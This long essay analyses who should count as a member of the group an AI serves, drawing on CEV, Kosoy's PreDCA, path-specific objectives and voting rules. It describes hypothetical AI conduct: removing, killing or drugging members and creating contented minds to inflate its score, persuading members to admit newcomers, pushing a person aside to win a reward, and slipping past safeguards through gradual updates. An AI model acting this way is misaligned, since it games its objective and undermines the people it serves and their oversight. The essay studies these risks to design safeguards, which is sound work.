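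An AI that follows its members' wishes faces the same problem. It gains nothing by killing a member only if it keeps giving weight to that member's wishes afterwards, but then within about a century everyone whose wishes it follows would be dead. If it ignores the dead, each death gives the survivors more influence. A tontine, an old kind of investment in which the shares of members who die pass to the rest, gives its members a motive for murder in the same way.

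A list also excludes everyone born later. After fifty years, the daughter might be the only one of the household's four original members still alive, and the assistant would answer only to her, even though her younger brother and sister and all their children lived there too. CEV's defenders reply that living people can choose to include others, but the brother's say would then depend on the daughter's goodwill.

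Naming a person also doesn't fix what that person wants. At sixty, the daughter may disagree with nearly everything she believed when her parents drew up the list. The assistant can follow her present wishes, which it has had fifty years to influence, or the wishes recorded when she was a child. If she has made ten thousand copies of herself by then, her one entry on the list will match 10,001 people.

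### Acting before the date

People, as well as the AI, may have reasons to change the membership. Baum imagines two countries, one that invests in AI research and one that invests in weapons. The first country builds an advanced AI and, for ethical reasons, gives standing to all current humans. The second country then kills everyone in the first, and the AI follows the values of the people who are left.

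In Baum's example, the loser of a race to build powerful AI still gets its way, because the winner chose to count everyone. The attack could also go badly wrong for the attacker. Baum points out that governments considered nuclear war for decades before scientists discovered nuclear winter, which would also threaten the country that struck first.

The attack succeeds because "all current humans" means whoever is alive when the AI acts. A list drawn up beforehand would defeat it, provided the AI still gave weight to the wishes of listed people who had died. But if the first country announced that it would draw up its list next June, the second could attack in May. It is much safer to announce a date that has already passed, because killing or creating people now can't change who was alive then.

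Even then, governments that expected such a list could prepare for it without knowing the date. Baum notes that Israel has long had a fertility policy aimed partly at keeping a Jewish majority, and that many countries have used forced sterilisation to limit the size of particular populations. These methods take decades, but if AIs had standing, copying them would be much quicker.

No date is neutral, either. Baum argues that Indigenous peoples would make up a much larger share of humanity if they had not suffered genocide, though imported diseases make it hard to say how much larger. He adds that they tend to place more value on nonhumans and future generations, so an AI that counted everyone alive today would give those values less weight because of past killings. An earlier date would help only if somebody could work out what people who died centuries ago wanted.

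### Kosoy's precursors

In 2022, Vanessa Kosoy, who is trying to develop a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, proposed a rule for identifying the people an AI serves without a list of names. She called it PreDCA, short for "precursor detection, classification and assistance". The AI would work out what the world was like before anyone switched it on, find the people who could have stopped this from happening, and adopt their goals.

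The AI would begin by working out which programs the universe is running. A program here can be any process that carries out a computation, including a human brain. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, by Kosoy and Appel, develops the mathematics for this. Roughly, the AI checks whether the physical world would look different if a program had produced a different output. For example, if a different output would have made a robot turn left instead of right, something in the world is running that program. Marcus Ogren's *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) gives the example of 7 × 9, which the universe has computed if anyone has typed it into a working calculator, done it in their head or arranged 63 objects in a 7-by-9 grid.

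The AI would then decide which of these programs are agents, meaning that they pursue goals. To do this, it compares what a program achieves with what random behaviour would achieve in its place:

g(G|U) = −log₂ Pr[U(⌈G⌉, π) ≥ U(⌈G⌉, G*)]

G is the program, and U is a utility function, which scores each outcome by how well it meets some goal. A policy is a complete plan for what to do in every situation. G* is the policy the program actually follows, and π is a policy picked at random from ξ, the set of all policies it could have followed. ⌈G⌉ is the program's boundary with the rest of the world, where information comes in and actions go out, so U(⌈G⌉, π) is the score the world would get if a program with policy π replaced G. Pr is the probability that the random policy does at least as well as the real one, and g rises by 1 each time that probability halves.

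Any object does well at a goal invented to fit it. A table, for example, is perfect at being exactly that table. Kosoy therefore subtracts K(U), the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies the goal U. The agency of a program G is then g(G|U) − K(U), and the AI looks for the goal that maximizes this value.

Suppose someone offers a woman a red fruit and a green one twenty times, putting the red one on her left or right at random, and she always takes the red one. Only about one random policy in a million (2²⁰) would do as well, so g is 20. If the goal "take red fruit" takes 5 bits to write down, her agency is 20 − 5 = 15. Her choices also perfectly fit the goal of reaching left, right, right, left and so on, but that sequence takes about 20 bits to write down, so her agency for that goal is about 0, and the AI concludes that she likes red fruit.

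Next, the AI looks for its precursors. An agent is a precursor if it could have followed some policy under which the AI's code would never have run. The engineer who switched the AI on is a precursor, and so is a neighbour who could have cut its power cable. Kosoy recognised that the definition might also include every human who ever lived, and perhaps some earlier hominids, since many of them could have changed history enough to prevent the AI from running.

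The AI therefore has to decide which precursors to serve. Kosoy first suggested a rough classifier, based partly on neuroscience, to pick out the humans. She later added a test for finding the user. The user sees everything the AI displays, and the AI observes much of what the user does in response, so in its first moments the AI has a closer two-way connection with the user than with anyone else. Once the AI has identified the right people, it combines their goals and acts on the result.

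If the care home's AI followed this rule, it would gain nothing by changing the group. An agent whose existence depends on what the AI does can't be a precursor, so creating contented residents would not add to the goals it serves. Moving the tenth resident out would not change the fact that his mind was running before the AI was, and drugging him would not change what he wanted then. Killing him would frustrate one of the goals the AI serves, because he presumably wanted to live. This assumes that he qualified as a precursor, perhaps because he could have talked the owners out of buying the AI.

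### Births, uploads and copies under the rule

Kosoy doesn't discuss cases like those in the household, so what follows is an inference from her definitions. The son would have no say, because he was born after the family switched the assistant on. A baby already in the house might count as a precursor, someone who could have stopped the AI. The definition allows any policy at all, and a baby that screamed every night might have left its parents too exhausted to set up an assistant. But the baby would probably fail the test for being the user. The precursor rule is close to Yudkowsky's argument about whose cooperation the builders need, and it has the same problem with people who have no power.

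The hardware an upload runs on would not affect its eligibility for membership. Ogren explains that an AI using this framework cares whether a person's computation takes place, but not whether it takes place in a human brain or on a supercomputer under Siberia. Kosoy has also written that any program known to be functionally equivalent to an uploaded human is itself an uploaded human. An emulation that was running before the family got its assistant would therefore be as eligible as a living man.

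The grandfather's emulation started after membership was fixed, so it adds no member. The grandfather already counts through the goals he had while he was alive, and the emulation can't change them. If the emulation has come to hate the house he loved, the assistant would still act on his goals, unless he had also wanted it to respect any later change of mind. Whether the emulation is really the grandfather would make little difference to what the assistant does, which is a considerable advantage over defining the group by a list of names.

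Exact copies would probably count once, because in Kosoy and Appel's framework it matters whether a computation runs, but there is no definite number of times that it runs. If the daughter had started ten thousand identical copies before the family switched the assistant on, they would give her no extra influence. This is awkward for welfare, because a second identical copy in pain would seem to add no suffering, whereas Bostrom and Shulman think it would double the suffering.

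Copies that have begun to differ are harder to classify. An agent's policy covers every situation it could meet, so two copies with different experiences could still be the same program with different inputs. If so, the daughter's lineage has one member however much the copies differ. If the AI instead treats each copy's memories as part of the program, there are 10,001 agents, and anyone who knew when the AI would start could gain influence by copying themselves the week before. Either way, copies made after the AI starts would not count.

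### Mistaking someone else for the user

One objection to PreDCA is that the AI could be wrong about who its user is. An AI that prefers simple explanations might wrongly conclude that it is inside a simulation, because a simulated world could have a shorter description than the real one. It would then identify whoever ran the simulation as its precursors, since they could have prevented it from existing, and serve them instead of its actual users.

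Kosoy's first defence was to discard any hypothesis in which some precursor was clearly not a human, an animal or an earlier AI. A critic replied that the AI would have to consider a vast number of hypotheses, and that some imaginary simulators would resemble humans closely enough to pass. Kosoy then said she no longer thought this filter necessary. The AI would count anyone closely enough connected to it as a user, and would discard any hypothesis with no user or more than one.

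The critic suggested that simulators might alter small details of the simulated world so that they, rather than the human, were closely connected to the AI. Kosoy answered that a simulation has to reproduce everything the AI can observe, including the user's responses to it, or the AI's observations will prove the hypothesis false. She added that small delays would still leave the user close enough. She was more concerned that a simulation's model of the user might be too crude to count as an agent, and thought the definition might have to include crude models of people.

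She also relies on a conjecture from *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) that two agents should reach similar beliefs if they reason in this way, live in the same universe, start with similar assumptions and share most of their evidence. The AI would then believe it was working for simulators only if the user would believe it too, given the same evidence. This would be a strong safeguard, but nobody has proved the conjecture, and Kosoy is unsure whether humans reason in the way it requires.

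Another criticism was that the test for running programs actually detects which outputs the world contains information about. Suppose one program searches for a proof that a mathematical theory is consistent. Another simulates a man who gets an electric shock if the theory turns out to be inconsistent, and reports whether he screamed. Anyone who knows the first program's answer also knows the second's, so running the first might seem to bring the man into existence. Kosoy replied that really simulating him would involve many other computations, covering everything he did while he waited, and a single answer can't replace them all. This seems right, and it would also help the assistant distinguish the grandfather's emulation from a chatbot that happened to give some of the same answers.

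A more ordinary weakness of the agency formula is that g grows with every choice the woman makes, while the goal of "doing exactly what this brain would do" takes a large but fixed number of bits to specify. After enough choices, the AI might decide that her only goal was to behave as she does, and so learn nothing about how to help her. Kosoy argues in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that a later version of the measure would usually reject such a goal, though she says she knows little about its other properties.

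PreDCA also relies on the AI's knowledge of the past. Someone trying to mislead it could destroy records or plant false ones before it started. A defender of the scheme replied that such interference leaves traces, and that an AI too weak to find them would probably be too weak to do much harm. The questioner was unconvinced, because blowing up enough at once might destroy more evidence than anyone could recover. In Baum's example, the second country could bomb the archives as well as the people.

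Kosoy herself lists a weakness that seems more serious for a rule about membership. Once the AI is confident it has identified its precursors, it will defer to them only as far as their earlier goals require. If it has picked the wrong people, the right ones can't simply tell it to start again. She thinks better tools for inspecting the AI's reasoning would reduce this danger. She doesn't see locking in the users' goals as a real problem, because if they wanted to leave some decisions to later generations, the AI would do that. As with CEV, later generations would then depend on what earlier people happened to want.

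### What Kosoy has changed since

By 2023 Kosoy had turned PreDCA into a scheme called Physicalist Superimitation, which she later renamed Computational Superimitation. The AI would still work out a person's goals from their past alone, so it would have no incentive to change the person. But the new version drops the search for precursors and assumes a single user, and *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* leaves groups "as an exercise to the reader".

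That exercise would be difficult, because the rule for discarding hypotheses still applies. Read literally, the rule means an AI switched on in front of the whole family would find four users and reject the true hypothesis about its own situation. Kosoy warns that only the user should be in the room, or the AI might blend two agents together, as in the film *The Fly*.

In a refinement, the AI strikes a bargain among all the possible users, using John Nash's standard formula from game theory. But the possible users are rival guesses about who one person is, so the bargain would not settle a disagreement between the mother and the father. In a footnote, Kosoy speculates that the AI might arrange cooperation among everyone who could have affected its creation. That would bring the precursors back, though she doesn't explain how it would work.

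Ogren's 2025 paper removes one limitation of the original mathematics, in which running an extra computation could never make the world worse. The destruction of everything was therefore the worst possible outcome, and an AI that reasoned this way could not represent a person who would rather some suffering had never happened.

The scheme remains informal, and nobody has built an AI that uses it. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, an undated funding proposal for her research group, Kosoy calls it "one candidate approach" and says the group is concentrating on more basic questions about how agents learn. The version that could serve a group has therefore not developed beyond the 2022 sketch.

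### Can descent settle who belongs?

A much simpler rule also relies on the past. Stuart Armstrong's *Declustering, reclustering, and filling in thingspace* describes how a powerful AI could change which category something belongs to without changing the thing itself. People classify animals largely by resemblance. An AI could engineer many new species that waddle on land, swim well and live in the cold, most of them mammals and all able to breed with penguins. Anyone classifying animals afresh would then group penguins with these "panguens" instead of with birds. Armstrong also describes how Abraham Lincoln could come to be classified as a bird, if the AI created a full range of hybrids between humans and birds, and hybrids between the other mammals and lizards.

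An AI that served humanity could use the same trick to add members or exclude them. It could create a range of intermediate beings between people and contented machines, until the machines looked like ordinary members. It could also surround an awkward minority with new creatures that resembled them, so that the minority seemed to belong to some other kind.

A commenter replied to Armstrong that penguins are birds because they descend from birds, and that no engineering can alter this because "you can't change the past". Panguens would then be hybrids of penguins and mammals, and penguins would still be birds. This is a good defence for existing members. The tenth resident had human parents, and the AI can't change that by putting new creatures in the rooms around him.

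Descent is much worse at keeping newcomers out. Suppose the care home's membership rule covered the ten residents and all their descendants. The AI could take cells from each resident and grow a hundred people from them, editing their genomes so that they were content with everything. The thousand newcomers would really be the residents' descendants, and if they were all at 1.0, the average would rise from 0.74 to 0.997. Requiring a minimum share of unedited genes would only limit how much editing the AI could do.

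Another commenter raised a similar problem, which is that designers can't ask an AI to increase the number of happy humans and also require those humans to have an origin the AI had nothing to do with. The first commenter suggested requiring only that their origin be caused, directly or indirectly, by humans. But that would admit microscopic smiley faces, as long as their exact shape depended on what humans are like. It would also admit the companion AI if that AI had learned from human writing. The second commenter pointed out that descent works as a test for being a bird because evolution produced birds with no AI involved.

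Designers could require that members have human parents and that the AI played no part in causing them to exist. This rule would exclude the thousand newcomers, but also almost every child born after the AI started work. Even a rescheduled dinner can change which child a couple has, so the parents' son would owe his existence to the assistant almost as surely as the companion does. A rule that admits the son but excludes the companion would have to distinguish between ways an AI can cause someone to exist.

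## Can membership stay open without letting the AI control it?

Families can tell a new son from a lodger without a theory of causation. They decide whom to accept, usually one person at a time, and a group served by an AI could grow the same way. An open membership rule would then have to admit newcomers without rewarding the AI for choosing them.

### Let the members vote

A newcomer could join only if the existing members voted for it, and it would have no vote on its own admission. In *Hogg v Cramphorn*, an English judge used much the same arrangement when he let shareholders decide whether to keep improperly issued shares. In the care home, the ten cheerful people would not count towards the average when they moved in, so the AI couldn't improve its results just by opening a new wing.

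But the newcomers would count once the residents admitted them, and the average would then rise from 0.74 to 0.87. So the AI still gains from the newcomers, but it has to change the residents' minds first. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) collects evidence that AI can do this. In one experiment, GPT-4 was more persuasive than humans 64.4 percent of the time when it had basic demographic facts about the people it was trying to persuade. In another, short conversations with an AI weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20 percent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Today's leading models are far more capable than the ones in those experiments.

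Requiring a unanimous vote instead of three votes out of four would help. Suppose all four members of the household start out against admitting the companion AI, and the assistant has an independent 60 percent chance of winning over each of them. It then has about a 48 percent chance of getting at least three votes, but only a 13 percent chance of getting all four. If it can bring about a fresh vote every month, and each attempt is independent, its chance of getting at least one unanimous vote within a year rises to 81 percent. The family would therefore also need a long gap between votes. Unanimity has the drawback that a bad-tempered grandfather could keep out the edited daughter on his own.

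An assistant can also keep newcomers out unintentionally. In Tomašev and colleagues' model, a personal assistant learns its user's values and, by acting on them, pulls the user back towards them. If it updates slowly, people keep their old values after their circumstances have changed. Suppose the father starts at 0 on a scale from 0 to 1 of how far he accepts digital relatives, and living with his own father's emulation moves him a tenth of the remaining way towards 1 each month. He would reach 0.72 in a year. If an assistant with an outdated picture of him also pulls him 40 percent of the way back towards 0 each month, he never gets past 0.2. He would also keep trusting the assistant, because in the model trust depends on how well the assistant matches its user, even if both have failed to adjust.

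Bostrom and Shulman suggest protections against persuasion, including "guardian AIs" that stand between people and very persuasive systems. They also suggest letting a saved earlier version of a digital mind review later changes and veto them. If the daughter were an emulation, the family could ask a version of her saved before the companion arrived whether her change of mind looked genuine. Her parents couldn't be checked this way because they have no saved versions.

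The family could avoid much of the pressure by voting on a newcomer before anyone makes it. They could refuse a companion in June without hurting it, but by December a refusal would disappoint a companion with wishes of its own and a mother who had grown fond of it.

Even an honest vote needs an assistant that can tell members apart. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) explains that developers usually train language models to satisfy one principal and that these models treat other people as sources of information. One workaround is to put everyone's messages into a single user's turn, each labeled with a name. The paper argues that serving several principals is a different kind of problem because each has their own aims and privacy to protect. An assistant that relied on names typed into a conversation would be poorly suited to counting votes about a person it had created.

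### Count whoever would have belonged anyway

Another rule is to count the people who would have belonged if the AI had done nothing. This excludes the ten cheerful people, who would not have lived in the care home, and includes the tenth resident, who would have stayed.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, examined a rule of this kind for people's wishes. It scores an AI's actions as people would have judged them if their wishes had developed without the AI. Adapted to membership, the formula would be:

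score(a) = Σₘ P(m | the AI does nothing) × Vₘ(a)

Here a is the AI's action and m is a possible membership of the group. P is the chance that the group would have had that membership if the AI had done nothing, and Vₘ(a) measures how well the action serves those people. Suppose there was a 30 percent chance that an aunt would move into the household if the assistant did nothing. The assistant plans to turn the spare room into a study, which scores 0.8 for the original four members and 0.5 for the four plus the aunt. The plan's score is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.71, and the assistant can't raise it by talking the aunt out of moving in.

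It is harder to decide whether the parents' son belongs to the group, because a different dinner date would have produced a different child. The family could count "any child the parents have" as a member, since the parents would have had a child anyway. But the assistant could then steer them towards having a child who was easy to please.

Carroll and colleagues found that judging an AI by the wishes people would have had without it can still reward the AI for influencing them. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet, though he would hate the life. An AI that serves this longing, which he would have had anyway, makes him a poet and leaves him miserable. Similarly, an assistant that serves the people who would have been in the household without it might still fill the house with new minds if those people liked the idea. A stricter version forbids the AI to change how people's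 wishes develop at all, but in most of the examples the only policy that met this condition was to do nothing.

Carroll and colleagues also considered allowing an AI to influence a person only if that person would rate the result at least as highly as inaction in every state of mind they could reach. A similar test for membership would require the approval of every group that could result. It would stop the AI in the settlement from creating group A, because the ten people already there prefer that it create nobody. But it could also block almost any useful action in a group with many disagreements.

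All these rules depend on what would have happened without the AI, and after a while that question may have no answer. Suppose AIs have helped to run schools, hospitals and newspapers for thirty years. A world without them might be one that had banned them, and its people would probably be unusually cautious about new technology. A world where AIs are useful but influence nobody is almost impossible to imagine, because useful services change how people live.

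*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) supports this objection with evidence that people form preferences through interaction, including with whoever asks about them. For example, people look more favourably on a medical treatment when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, even though the odds are the same. So an uninfluenced preference is hard to find, and in many cases may never have existed.

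Theorists can avoid the problem by assuming that the AI can't influence people's preferences. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), a person's preferences can change from round to round, but the whole sequence is fixed before the game begins, so the assistant has to keep up with changes it can't cause. That assumption is reasonable for many small tasks, but it excludes cases like an assistant that has spent months encouraging a lonely woman to like a machine.

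A baseline is more practical over short periods. The care home's owners could estimate who would have lived there this month under the previous manager, but after thirty years that estimate would become guesswork. If they instead reset the baseline each January to whoever lived there, an AI that moved the tenth resident out in December would have removed him from the baseline too.

### Give the AI no credit for changing the group

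*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes a method that could let the AI respond to changes in a group without giving it an incentive to cause them.

The care home can be drawn as a diagram of boxes joined by arrows. The first box, the AI's decision, has arrows to "how residents are treated" and "who lives in the home". Both of these have arrows to "how people feel", since company affects people's feelings as well as care. Another arrow runs from "who lives in the home" to "who counts". The score depends on "how people feel" and "who counts".

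*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) gives a test for finding incentives in such a diagram. If the AI could choose its effect on one box separately from its effects on everything else, would that choice matter to its results? If so, it has an incentive to control the box. The care home's AI has an incentive to control "who counts", because replacing the tenth resident with a cheerful stranger in that box would raise the average.

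A path-specific objective calculates the score without the arrow into "who counts". Instead, it counts whoever would have counted after some default decision, such as leaving admissions alone. Treating the tenth resident still raises the average from 0.74 to 0.77. Moving him out leaves it at 0.74, because he still counts and is still in pain. Admitting ten cheerful strangers also leaves it at 0.74, unless they make the original residents happier. If one of them befriends the tenth resident and cheers him up, the AI gets credit, because the objective keeps the arrow from "who lives in the home" to "how people feel".

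Unlike a fixed list, this method lets the AI adapt when the group changes for reasons other than its own actions. In a small test by Farquhar and colleagues, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person blocks the short path. Taking the long path earns 1 point. Pushing the person into the river earns nothing in itself but opens the short path, which earns 10. An ordinary agent pushes. An agent whose score treats the person as still standing there takes the long path, but it will use the short path if the person has already fallen into the river by accident. Similarly, the care home's AI could start serving a resident's sister who had moved in by her own choice.

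The method still needs a default, so it has some of the same problems as imagining an inactive AI, but designers can start from the present at each decision instead of reconstructing thirty years of history. They can't measure the result by experiment over several steps, because it combines the consequences of one decision with the membership that would have followed a different one, so they need a simulation or extra assumptions.

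Removing an AI's incentive to change something also doesn't stop the AI from changing it by accident. Farquhar and colleagues say their method suits things that targeted pressure can change but careless handling can't. They used it to protect readers' interests in the simulated news service that Krueger and colleagues had built. Those interests drifted more slowly, with little loss of accuracy, but they still drifted, and even random recommendations changed them.

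Farquhar and colleagues did not protect "loyalty", which determined how often each type of reader used the service, because they thought it fair for a recommender to win readers by serving them well. In their experiment, the mix of readers changed about as fast as before. Protecting loyalty would have removed the recommender's incentive to seek a more predictable audience, but it would not have kept poorly served readers from leaving. In the simulation by Hashimoto and colleagues, the smaller group left even though the program had no incentive to drive anyone away.

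### Welfare first, authority later

Someone the AI creates can count as a beneficiary before gaining any authority. Under this rule, the assistant would have to consider the companion's welfare from the first day. The companion would get a say only after a waiting period, by a family vote or through a guardian. The settlement could then create the 20 members of group A without immediately giving them a two-to-one majority over the ten people already there.

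This doesn't remove the composition effect if the AI gets credit for the total happiness of beneficiaries, because it could still raise that total by creating a thousand contented minds. The AI should have a duty to treat whoever exists well, but get no reward for adding more beneficiaries.

The obvious objection is that the rule creates a class of minds that other people govern. Bostrom and Shulman think the most important purpose of their principles against discrimination is to prevent digital minds from becoming an "abused subordinate caste". They also warn that one unusually compliant mind could make enough copies of itself to form an enormous exploited underclass.

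*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) develops the complaint through Emma, an imaginary brain emulation whom a company trains to be safe and useful. The paper argues that she is wronged in many ways, including by being denied a political voice. It accepts that she may need a welfare officer at the company to defend her interests, but argues that this would be far from enough, because she is also subject to wider social, legal and political systems, and the company can't make sure that all of them represent her. The company also limits Emma's abilities, and the paper argues that letting her develop them later wouldn't undo the wrong of having stopped her. One could make the same argument about a vote delayed by eighteen years.

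Emma's agreement would not settle the matter either, because the company would have to shape her before she could consent to being shaped. Even a mind that enjoyed serving from the start might never have had a chance to reconsider its values. The paper adds that her treatment would need a justification even if there were only a 1 percent chance that she had interests like a human's.

Emma also suffers deception, confinement and manipulation, so her case is a stronger argument against those than against a delayed vote. Children and immigrants also wait for votes, and their wait is easier to defend when it ends on a known date and they have other rights in the meantime. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a case for letting digital people own property, make contracts and sue humans, though it warns that some rights could make a takeover easier. The companion could also have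 authority over only some subjects. If it could decide from the start whether anyone may alter, copy or delete it, the family would have much less power over it, even if it had no vote on selling the grandfather's house.

Letting existing members decide when the wait ends would be risky, because most digital minds might then wait indefinitely. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), about fifty experts forecast public opinion ten years after the creation of the first digital mind. Their median forecast was that half of citizens would want digital minds to have basic protection from harm, but only 30 percent would want them to have civil rights beyond that.

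A guaranteed date avoids this but, as with copies, rewards anyone who plans far enough ahead. The family would therefore also have to limit how many minds anyone may create.

### Limits that the members can't vote away

Some limits on creating new minds could apply regardless of what the members wanted or what raised the AI's score. Bostrom and Shulman want rules on the creation of digital minds partly because companies and states may lack the sympathy that parents usually have for their children. They would also prefer new minds whose wishes don't conflict strongly with those of the existing population. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests minimum standards for the kinds of mind that society allows. If an AI needed a licence for each new mind, it could not lawfully add many of them to a household overnight.

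Enforcing such a limit could mean inspecting private computers, since anyone with enough hardware could start minds in secret. Bostrom and Shulman suggest using a digital mind as the inspector, with full access to the machine. It would report only whether it had found a crime, then discard its memories of the inspection. People would have to trust the inspector. A persuasive AI could also try to influence the licensing office instead of the family, and a licence to create minds wouldn't protect the tenth resident from removal.

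Baum offers three grounds for judging any manipulation of a group, including the removal of members: whether the group's existing decision-making process supports or opposes it, whether it improves or worsens the way the group counts people and their values, and whether it is good or bad under some independent ethical theory. If a dictator makes the laws, the third may be the only ground on which to condemn killing people to change the result.

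Baum therefore considers AIs that combine social choice with another kind of ethics. In his example, an AI mainly maximises total experienced utility (roughly, total happiness) and follows society's values wherever this doesn't significantly reduce that total. Such an AI could refuse a majority that wanted to do something terrible. But it would be a poor defence against the composition effect, because mass-producing happy minds might be the most efficient way to raise the total. Baum also notes that people could manipulate a framework based on happiness by altering how much sentient beings can experience. A hybrid that forbade the AI to remove members to improve its results would suit the care home better.

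Reserving a share of resources for existing members would limit what they could lose if newcomers outvoted them, provided the newcomers couldn't vote to take that share away. Bostrom and Shulman imagine giving 99.99 percent of resources to digital minds that benefit exceptionally from them, and 0.01 percent to humans. On the total view, this is about 99.99 percent as good as giving those minds everything. Given the wealth digital minds could create, it might also be at least 90 percent as good, from an ordinary human perspective, as giving humans everything.

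Company law suggests a limit based on the AI's reasons. The family gave the assistant control of the household's machines to make their lives easier, not to decide who belongs to the family. A reviewer could ask whether the assistant would have made the same decision without the improper benefit, and check by rerunning the decision with that benefit removed. Lord Sumption proposed the same question for company directors.

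Such a test could miss cases like the companion. The assistant built it because the mother was lonely, and would probably have built it even if a contented new member did not raise its score. The decision would pass the test, but the family would still have somebody new in the house with a claim to join. The test also misses drift, because drift has no purpose. A capable AI might also recognise the rerun and behave better in it.

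### Which rules work together?

Admission by vote works well with a path-specific score. The vote lets the group grow, and the score removes the AI's main reason to influence the vote. Limits on creation work well with delayed authority, because a family can more easily care for newcomers and eventually admit them when only a few are waiting.

Some of the other rules conflict with each other. A baseline without the AI would keep excluding a companion the family had voted in, so it's better to use that baseline only to choose the default for a path-specific score. Baum's example of a hybrid would undo the effect of that score, because its main aim rewards the AI for adding happy minds. The family also can't vote freely on whether to admit a newcomer if that newcomer is guaranteed admission by a certain date, so it has to decide which newcomers get a vote and which get a date.

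Suppose the parents adopt several rules together when they first get the assistant. The assistant may not start a mind or arrange for an embryo to be edited unless every adult member asks for it and an independent body approves. When it scores a decision, it counts only the people who would have counted if it had not changed the household's membership. Anyone new is a beneficiary at once. Members' children gain a say at 18. Other newcomers can join by a vote, and each has a guardian from outside the family who can ask a court to admit them after ten years.

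The edited daughter fits these rules fairly easily. Her parents ask for the edits, the independent body approves them and a clinic carries them out. She is a beneficiary from birth and gets a say at 18, because no rule mentions her genome.

The assistant's advice needs more care. Suppose the parents ask how to protect their daughter from heart disease, and the assistant also recommends an edit that would make her placid. Her contentment adds nothing to the score for that decision, because she doesn't count in it. But a placid child might make the parents happier, and they do count. The family could exclude that effect from the score too, but then the assistant would get no credit for pleasing the parents by helping their son with his homework. The independent body would have to guard against such edits instead, perhaps by allowing edits that prevent disease and refusing those that make children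 easier to please. If the assistant still got an improper edit approved, the family could take medical decisions away from it, but the daughter would keep her place in the group.

The companion would probably never have existed under these rules, because nobody asked for it. The assistant would have had to tell the family that the mother was lonely and let them choose between, say, more visits from friends and a new mind. If they all chose the new mind, they would know before it existed that it might later ask to join. The new mind would have a guardian and could refuse alteration or deletion, but it would have no vote on the house until the family or a court admitted it. If the assistant had built the companion without permission, the companion would get the same protection, since it had done nothing wrong. The companion's contentment would not have improved the assistant's score for deciding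 to build it.

The assistant could still get around most of these safeguards by making changes gradually. The mother might begin with an ordinary chat program that remembers her birthday. The assistant could improve the program's memory, give it a voice and let it make its own plans, one update at a time, until it arguably had interests. Nobody would have asked the family's permission or applied to the independent body, because no single update would have counted as creating a mind. The mother might already be calling the program one of the family before anyone thought of finding it a guardian.
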